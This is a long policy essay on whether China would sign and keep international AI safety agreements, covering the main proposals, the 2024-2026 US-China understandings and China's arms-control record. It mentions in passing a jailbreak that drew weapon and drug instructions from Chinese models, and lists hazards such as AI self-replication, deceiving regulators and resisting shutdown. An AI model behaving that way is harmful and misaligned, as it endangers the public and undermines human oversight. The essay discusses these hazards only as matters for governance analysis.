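# Would China agree to and comply with international AI safety agreements?

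## The kinds of agreement and the arguments about China

An AI safety agreement is a commitment between states meant to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. It can range from a joint statement to a binding treaty. The dangers are mostly misuse, such as cyberattacks or the design of pathogens, and loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The United States and China build most of the world's frontier models (the most capable models of their time), so an agreement that did not include both countries would leave much of the danger in place.

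Arguments about China's part in such an agreement often conflate whether China would sign with whether it would then comply. A government may sign an agreement it intends to ignore, or refuse to sign one whose terms it already follows at home for its own reasons. Both answers also depend on what the agreement requires, because a government gives up much less by promising to answer the telephone than by promising to stop training larger models.

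### Four kinds of agreement

The least demanding kind of agreement is a statement of principle. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's former national security adviser discusses this example in Sullivan (2026), *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. A country that joins such a statement gives up little more than the freedom to say the opposite in public. Only acting against the principle, for instance by giving a machine launch authority, would breach it, and the other side would probably never see that. Agreement is therefore easy to get, but it is poor evidence of how a country will act later.

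A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that helps rivals understand what the other is doing without limiting what they build. One example is the incident channel, the line for warnings about serious AI incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026. Such measures require parties to give up information. A government that reports an accident admits a weakness and may reveal what its systems can do. Because the step is voluntary, neither side can breach it in the legal sense, but it fails if one side leaves a call unanswered or doesn't report an incident and the other learns of it from the newspapers.

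Shared testing standards would affect how companies work. Two governments would agree on which dangerous abilities to test for, how to test for them, and perhaps which results should delay a release. Daniel Castro argues in ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) that they would not need common laws to do this. Each government would give up some control over release dates and some testing know-how. The know-how is sensitive because a method for testing whether a model can design a pathogen may be similar to a method for building a model that can. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, offers the rule of thumb that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

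A developer would breach a testing standard if it skipped an agreed test, as would a government that passed on a false result. Outsiders could catch some of these breaches, because anyone can retest a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, and leading Chinese developers publish theirs. Outsiders can't retest models that a company or an army keeps to itself.

The most demanding kind of agreement is a binding limit on training or on compute, the computing power used to train and run models. A party to it gives up AI capability, and perhaps military and economic standing. A breach, such as a training run above the cap or an undeclared data centre, is easy to define but may be hard to detect, and a party that went undetected could gain a great deal. This is why most of the sceptics' case concerns this kind of agreement, and why verification, the means by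 which one party checks on another, matters most here.

### One word for safety and security

Two governments can sign the same text and understand it differently. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, as the Center for AI Policy noted in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*. In official texts it can cover accidents, misuse, cyberattack or political content. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the ChinAI newsletter, includes both meanings in the title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

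In China, "AI safety" also covers political content, as a standard for generative AI shows. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined the version that regulators released in March 2025 in the name of "AI safety". It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. When Colville asked models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, in English, for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, they gave assurances about government policy but named no programmes. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to these standards. Western readers who take "AI safety" in that pledge to mean only preventing runaway AI are therefore reading too much into it.

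Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake of treating *anquan* as meaning only "censorship". In February 2024 the official standards committee TC260 issued the technical document from which the national standard grew. In a talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI explained that, besides its main categories of risk, the document advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication, self-modification and help with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. Ng added that it contained no concrete tests for these risks, and that the first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, dropped them. Anyone drafting an agreement would therefore do better to name the hazard, such as a model that copies itself without permission, than to rely on the word *anquan*.

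### The case for expecting cooperation

The case rests on three premises: that China's government takes the dangers seriously, that experts on both sides can agree on what the dangers are, and that rivals who share a danger can make deals about it.

Much of the evidence that the Chinese government takes AI safety seriously comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025) describes Concordia's founder as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI with a background in investment banking. Concordia's staff take part in UN work, AI summits and Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts from rival states. It has also written a risk management framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. This position lets Concordia follow Chinese policy closely, but also gives it a reason to stay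 on good terms with the policymakers it writes about.

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse (2025) cites China's actions as well as its speeches. Regulators require safety assessments before a generative AI service launches, and they had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. The national emergency plan lists AI safety beside pandemics and cyberattacks. Tse says Chinese leaders regard safety as a condition of developing AI quickly, so they need not see regulation as a sacrifice. Ng's talk adds that developers already register their models and file self-assessments, and that regulators could add questions about biological weapons to the same forms. This evidence shows that China could carry out a testing standard if its leaders wanted one. Tse concludes only that Washington should resume talks, and the argument does not imply that Beijing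 would accept a cap on compute.

Colville replied in a later piece for the China Media Project that the regulation has not produced safe models. Colville got instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax from DeepSeek-R1 by using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. The trick also worked on Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. An official expert commentary on one Chinese safety framework said that part of the framework's purpose was to win international trust so that Chinese AI could expand abroad. Concordia AI's own reporting also gives grounds for caution. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, noted that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Its 2025 annual report called enforcement by the two leading regulators "selective and uneven", and *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* uses this finding to ask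 whether such agencies could enforce an international treaty.

For agreement among experts, the main evidence is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Western and Chinese scientists have held since October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, convened it with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of Baidu. The signatory lists in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024 the chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed too. That meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), under which no AI system should:

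- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. They also wanted each country's access to world markets to depend on an international audit of its rules. Both proposals are near the demanding end of the scale, and prominent Chinese scientists were among the signatories.

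The Chinese scientists signed the statement as individuals, and none of them had authority to commit the state. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), senior Chinese officials who met the group "expressed enthusiasm", which is a much weaker commitment than signing. The policy database AGORA lists the statement as "enacted", but only the meeting adopted it. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng do have a route to the government, because they also lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions with official backing. However, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget, and that its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

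The group has since moved towards proposals that states might find easier to accept. In London in April 2026, participants focused on cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The English text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) calls on governments and developers to set capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, so each can recognise the threat without giving up an advantage over the other. Delaying a release is a real sacrifice, but a smaller one than accepting a ceiling on capability.

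Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, drew on the Cold War to argue that rivals can make deals. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) recalled that Washington and Moscow, while racing for nuclear superiority, still banned atmospheric tests, limited missile defences and worked together to stop other states getting the bomb, because each feared the consequences for itself. Kissinger and Allison thought that only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models at the time, which gave the two countries a narrow window in which to set guidelines. They proposed that Biden and Xi meet privately and that each explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risk. A joint advisory group of scientists would follow,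 and in the longer run an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Kissinger and Allison acknowledged that their comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has limits. AI is built by companies rather than governments, software is harder to observe than warheads that inspectors can count, and the technology moves too fast for negotiations that last decades. They also rejected proposals for a pause or a global controlling body, arguing that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Their analogy therefore supports talks and confidence-building measures far better than it supports an early cap on training. Nuclear arms control has also weakened: as FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* recounts, the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and Russia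 suspended its part in New START in 2023.

### The sceptical case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential argument against relying on a treaty in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He starts from the premise that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of a year or two could then be as decisive as American technology was against Iraq in 1991, and he thinks it plausible that even months would be enough. He also expects China to be a serious competitor because it can build power plants faster than the United States and could steal the key algorithms.

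The next step in the argument is that both governments would fear AI enough to want a safety treaty only if they believed it was powerful. But governments that believed this would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good, so the same belief would give them a reason to cheat. Aschenbrenner calls this "breakout," in which one party leaves the deal, openly or in secret, and races to a lead that the other cannot reverse.

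A footnote explains why nuclear arms control is not a counterexample. The superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s but kept thousands of warheads each. That arrangement was stable because each side could still have destroyed the other even if one had cheated and rushed to build more. But a small secret programme can overturn the balance when the permitted level is close to zero or the technology is changing quickly.

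Washington would face the same temptation, so this reasoning does not depend on China being unusually dishonest. Aschenbrenner writes harshly about the Chinese Communist Party, but those passages concern what it would do with superintelligence. To argue about which kinds of deal hold, he draws on Cold War arms control, the arms limits that followed the First World War, nuclear non-proliferation and, in an aside, climate treaties. He does not examine whether China has kept the agreements it signed, and he assumes, without analysing verification, that a crash programme could stay secret. He does support an agreement later. Once an American-led coalition was clearly going to win, he thinks it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting non-proliferation and safety rules.

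The argument is valid, but its force depends on how much a small lead is worth and how likely the second party is to notice a violation in time to respond. Breaking the agreement would gain a party much less if a few months' lead were useful but the other side could survive it, or if the winner of the race could not control what it had built. The argument has little force against agreements that do not limit capability, such as one setting up a hotline, because breaking them would not give anyone a decisive lead. His alternative also needs a comfortable lead, ideally of about two years, which has become harder to count on. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks that Chinese AI poses to American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

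Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign an agreement. They think it wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone down, and because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts and agencies would hold American companies to the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies ignored them. They cite China's conduct under trade agreements and compare it with German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. They also argue that violations would be hard to verify, because a model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see.

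The article's evidence is uneven. China's past conduct is relevant to its future conduct, but it does not establish that China now intends to cheat, and the article offers no direct evidence of such an intention. The asymmetry in enforcement is real, but it supports the argument less clearly than the article suggests. Regulators who follow the Party's orders will enforce a limit when the leadership wants it enforced, so compliance depends on what the leadership wants. The article's remedy is also in tension with its claim that computing capacity cannot be inspected or capped. It asks the United States to deny China advanced chips, which requires someone to keep track of chips. Tracking exports is easier than inspecting a data centre on Chinese soil, but both are ways of monitoring computing capacity.

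Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", is meant to work despite this kind of distrust. Each country would test and safeguard its models for its own security, whatever the other did. Dialogue would let each side judge whether the other understood a risk and had worked on it. Sheehan concedes that understanding a risk does not guarantee action.

### How American and Western views have moved

The leaders of American AI companies have not taken a single position on China. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for export controls on chips to keep the United States and its allies in the lead. That summer Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The two positions are compatible, since someone can want to stay ahead of China and still think it shares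 their worries. By August 2026, after AI systems had hacked into computer networks, American technology companies were increasingly discussing stronger safeguards, including proposals to slow development. Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*, contrasts this with a Chinese view of AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweigh its risks. If that description is right, there is less reason to fear a Chinese breakout, and also less reason to hope that China would give up much for a limit on AI.

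Analysts' views have shifted more than once. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment's Matt Sheehan reported in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Chinese views were changing, but that safety concerns remained tied up with geopolitical competition. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese policy as swinging between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong China's leaders believe their technology and economy to be. If so, China's willingness to cooperate in one year is weak evidence of its willingness in the next.

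Few specialists now claim that Beijing ignores the dangers of AI, but they disagree about how much priority it gives them. Elmgren and colleagues judged in October 2025 that frontier safety came second to development and growth in China's policy, at home and abroad. In July 2026 Sheehan thought binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably out of reach for the time being and treated any that did come as a bonus. Sheehan also said the Americans should walk away from talks if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls.

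## What China has agreed to on AI so far

By early December 2026, China had agreed with the United States on a statement of principle about nuclear weapons, an AI dialogue and a promise to open an incident channel. The two governments had published no shared testing standard or limit on training, and none of their agreements on AI were legally binding. The texts still differ a good deal in how much they require, and those differences are the best evidence of what Beijing is willing to sign.

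### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint text. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides had agreed only to meet, and they held no second round before Joe Biden left office.

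The November 2024 statement went further. Meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House account, quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Both governments published the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar one, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it that May, so Xi accepted a principle that Washington had asked for.

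The statement covers only the decision to launch and leaves out the systems that inform it, such as early warning or software that recommends targets. Lonergan points out that AI in military decision-making can be destabilising even if neither country gives AI control of its nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", which he described only as "standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). No signed text appeared, though many observers had expected one, according to the technology news site TNW. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had continued to discuss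 AI around trade consultations.

The September summit turned this conversation into something more definite. Lonergan recounts that American officials proposed a way to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China accepted the idea within about a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the wording that each government then published:

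| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits | exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | agreed to establish one | agreed to establish one |

The US and Chinese versions of the agreement match in substance but use different names for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a White House announcement that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI. The Chinese text kept "AI". The difference is trivial, but it shows that one government's report of an agreement may not match what the other publishes.

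China's most concrete agreement with the United States on AI is the promise to establish a channel, because an outsider could eventually check whether the channel exists. But neither published text defines an incident or requires a country to report its own incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments also haven't explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Lonergan adds that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. China also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details.

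### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump, Bessent and the Chinese government have given different accounts of what the two leaders agreed about AI.

Trump told NBC News that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", in the wording of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Asked what "minimum" meant, Trump said they had not gone into definitions, as the Danish newspaper B.T. also reported, citing Reuters, in *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi* (2026). On Fox News the same day, he said that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). Because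 the guardrails are undefined, neither country could breach them, so this amounts to a shared attitude.

Bessent gave a more specific account in a CNBC interview on 20 November, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carried from Reuters. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first rule is broader because it would also cover a drone choosing a target in a battle that had already begun. The second would let a commander order the attack and leave every later choice to machines.

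The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains neither rule. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's "security risks" and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's view and did not say that the leaders had agreed to it. "Security" presumably translates *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. The account does not mention military AI or guardrails.

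Beijing had not publicly confirmed Bessent's version. Its silence does not prove that Xi refused, since governments leave things out of their accounts of meetings for many reasons. But both governments published the nuclear principle in November 2024, and until they do the same for the military understanding, it is best treated as an American report of a conversation. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

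It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have been a small step towards shared testing standards. Neither the Chinese account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's CNBC interview mentions a session, and neither government appears to have announced one by early December. Both governments have also said they will create the incident channel, but there is no public sign that it is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

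### What China signed at international summits

China has also had to decide whether to sign the texts from the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain and from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). None of these texts is binding.

| Text | What it contains | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | General support for responsible military use | Endorsed | Endorsed |
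| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | AI should be safe; countries should cooperate on its risks | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Work towards identifying thresholds for severe risks | Did not sign | Signed |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | More detailed principles for military AI, including human control | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI, with little on severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
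| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Practical steps for responsible military use | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China signed the three most general texts but not the three that came closer to practical measures. These are only six cases, and governments rarely give their full reasons. Dislike of the hosts probably doesn't explain the pattern, since China signed texts in Britain and the Netherlands, which are American allies just as South Korea is. The Seoul ministerial statement matters most for judging a future agreement, because it pointed towards thresholds above which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. The Chinese government did not sign it, although Chinese companies later made voluntary safety pledges.

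### China's own proposals and the UN

China's Foreign Ministry published its own framework for governing AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. It supports testing and assessing AI systems according to their risk, and keeping them under human control. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt AI supply chains, a plain reference to American chip export controls. These objections show what China would want in return for cooperating, and negotiators who draw on the initiative's safety language should expect Chinese diplomats to raise them.

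The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 repeated the call for a widely accepted safety framework. At the Shanghai conference where China released the plan, Premier Li Qiang said that countries should form a global framework "as soon as possible". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes this passage and was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI. The plan and Li's remarks are invitations to other governments, and neither sets a threshold above which China would stop training or delay releasing a model.

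Li also proposed a new international body, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) followed in July 2026, based in Shanghai. Founding an organisation shows that China is willing to build an institution it can shape from the start, but it is much weaker evidence that China would accept limits on itself. Joining WAICO counts as a safety commitment only to the extent that its founding agreement requires members to address dangerous models, such as by testing them or reporting accidents. A duty to cooperate or share the benefits of AI would not be enough. Without the United States as a member, even strict rules would not apply to most of the world's frontier models.

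In his speech at the 2026 Shanghai conference, Xi came closer to the worries of Western safety researchers. He warned that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to MIRI. An incident channel would fit well with these measures, but it's less clear that a cap on capability would, because every measure Xi named is a way of managing AI while development continues.

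China would rather conduct most AI diplomacy through the United Nations. In September 2026, a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with the United States marked a change of position. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should remain the "main channel" and that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The UN suits China because developing countries, many of which support China's positions, have most of the votes in the General Assembly. But the UN is a poor place to work out how to test a model for dangerous abilities, because the methods are sensitive and some 190 governments would be involved.

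China and the United States have reached some agreement at the UN. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. These General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so each government could support the other's text while committing itself to very little.

### Military AI and the weapons China would restrict

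China has acknowledged the dangers of military AI for years. In a 2021 position paper quoted by Lonergan, it listed strategic miscalculation and "escalation of conflicts" among those dangers. But its position on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, is narrower than these warnings suggest.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on conventional weapons, China listed five features of the autonomous weapons it might ban: they would be lethal, operate without human intervention for the whole of a task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that went beyond what people expected. Armies have little reason to want a weapon they cannot switch off, so such a ban would leave most useful autonomous weapons legal. China was ready to ban the use of the weapons it described, but it treated their development separately.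 In December 2023, China abstained on a General Assembly resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, while the United States voted in favour.

If Xi really did agree in Shenzhen that humans should take part in any military decision made with AI, China gave up much of a position it had held for years, and it would be odd for Beijing to leave so large a change out of its own account. The promise would also be new for Washington. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean a person approving each attack. Bessent's narrower version, in which a human must be involved in launching a major operation, is easier to believe because it would constrain either military very little.

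### Counting statements as commitments

MIRI's memo lists more than a dozen pieces of evidence and concludes that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" since at least 2017, but only a few of them record something China agreed with another government. Several are statements by scientists such as Zeng Yi, speaking for themselves rather than the government. In others, a senior official calls on all countries to act. For example, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition" and offered to discuss robust rules under the UN. The oldest piece of evidence is the State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI.

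A better test is to look at the verb in each statement and ask what conduct would break the promise. "Affirmed the need" in the nuclear statement rules out one act that neither side was likely to commit. "Exchange views" commits China only to a meeting. "Agreed to establish" commits it to a working channel, and China will have broken that promise if none exists in a year. Xi's call to keep AI under human control can't be tested this way.

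The statements are better evidence of what Chinese officials believe, and those beliefs have shifted. The standards committee TC260 had dropped deception and self-replication from its 2024 draft national standard, but it published a new governance framework in September 2026. MIRI reports that the framework describes a trend towards AI improving itself, lists deception and disobedience among the risks of models, and discusses reports of models resisting shutdown. Naming these hazards in its own technical documents would make it easier for China to negotiate about them, but doesn't commit it to doing so.

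### Washington's part in the weak result

Chinese reluctance alone does not explain why these agreements are thin. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observed before the September summit that the United States and China each saw the other as the problem.

The Biden administration wanted talks and signed every summit text put before it, but did not publicly offer China a binding limit on AI. It preferred voluntary principles for military AI and opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. It also tightened chip controls while asking for dialogue, and Chinese diplomats complained about this in Geneva.

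Trump has gone further and rejected the idea of global rules. The United States declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, and that September a White House official told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected central control of AI by international bodies. Trump has also said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. On the day of the September 2026 summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In public remarks that day, Xi instead said both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

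In Shenzhen, Trump promised APEC members that he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reported, and then, within a day, praised minimum guardrails on television. The two positions can be reconciled, since a bilateral understanding would not create a global regulator. But a Chinese official reading both statements would have trouble telling what Washington was prepared to sign.

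The absence of a binding agreement is weaker evidence about China's willingness to sign one than it seems, because neither Biden nor Trump proposed a limit on training to Beijing, so China has had no such offer to refuse. Xi's calls for global governance have also carried little risk, since China is unlikely to have to live under global rules while the United States rejects them. The Seoul texts of 2024 are more informative, because the United States was ready to sign both and China was not.

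## How China has kept comparable commitments

China is not party to any binding international AI agreement, so any forecast of its compliance has to rely on how well it has kept other commitments and on what its companies and regulators have done about AI at home.

### Choosing the right comparisons

A past commitment is a useful guide to whether China would keep a proposed one if it required China to give up about as much, if outsiders could check it about as well, and if the same sort of people had to comply. Compliance with a ban on a weapon that the army doesn't want is poor evidence about compliance with a cap on compute. Trade agreements, which Dodge and Hochberg cite, are also a weak match, because a country can see a new tariff and respond with one of its own, whereas Aschenbrenner worries about a secret breach that nobody can reverse.

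The causes of a breach depend on who has to comply. Only a government can test a nuclear weapon, so a secret test means someone in authority ordered it. When thousands of factories must stop using a chemical, a breach may mean only that local officials ignored a factory that kept using it. Penalties may deter a government from cheating, but a government that can't control its firms may need better monitoring. An AI agreement could fail in either way, since companies train most frontier models but an army could train its own.

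| Commitment | Who had to comply | Outside checks | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Armed forces, chemical companies | Declarations and routine inspections | Low for a country that doesn't want the weapons |
| Nuclear test ban, signed 1996 | Nuclear weapons programme | Worldwide sensors, but no on-site inspections yet | High for a country enlarging its arsenal |
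| Pledge on commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Army, intelligence services, contractors | None agreed | Loss of stolen technology |
| Montreal Protocol ban on CFC-11 | Chemical and foam factories | National reports, independent air measurements | Low for the state, higher for small factories |

Much of the evidence on China's compliance with weapons agreements comes from the US State Department's annual compliance report. The report is one government's judgement of its rivals, and the public version leaves out classified evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence. But the report's wording varies by country. In the edition covering 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) judged that Russia and North Korea were violating the treaty on biological weapons, but wrote only that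 China's activities raised "concerns".

### Chemical and biological weapons

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Members must declare past weapons programmes and any plants that handle certain chemicals, and must admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). China has declared former production sites and hosted hundreds of inspections, many of them at commercial plants. The OPCW has not publicly accused China of breaching the convention.

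American doubts about China's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention concern its research on pharmaceutical-based agents, drugs that could incapacitate or kill people. Because of this work, the State Department reached no conclusion on China in its 2022 report, though it found that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to uphold the convention, according to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022). An American official repeated the concern about China at an OPCW conference in November 2024, The Washington Times (2025) reported. China maintains that it fully meets its obligations.

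The convention allows research for medicine and protection, and routine inspections cover factories far more often than laboratories. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site at short notice, but no member ever has. China has a good record at the sites inspectors visit, and the dispute over its compliance concerns sites that they have not inspected.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members exchange annual forms describing their laboratories and past programmes. China has filed one every year since 1989, which is a better record than most members have. Only a little over 110 of the 186 members filed in 2024. But the U.S. State Department objects that China's forms omit research on marine toxins and a past weapons programme. It believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production sites in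 Beijing and Lingbao, and China has never declared either site. China joined the convention in 1984, so on this account it knowingly broke the convention for several years. China denies ever having had an offensive programme, and the State Department concedes that it lacks the information to tell whether China dismantled the alleged programme.

These forms resemble the planned incident channel in that each government decides what to report. China could use the channel regularly and still leave out the accidents that matter most, such as those in military laboratories.

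### The disputed nuclear test

China conducted 45 known nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996 and then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which is part of the reason it has not entered into force. Meanwhile, both countries have said they will not test.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the ban on nuclear testing, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). DiNanno also said that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons of TNT and had hidden its explosions by "decoupling" them, which means setting off a device inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

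The public evidence neither proves nor refutes the charge. The treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, said it could reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more and that these events were far below that. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site. The signal had a feature that both explosions and earthquakes can produce, and NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies study quoted in IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026).

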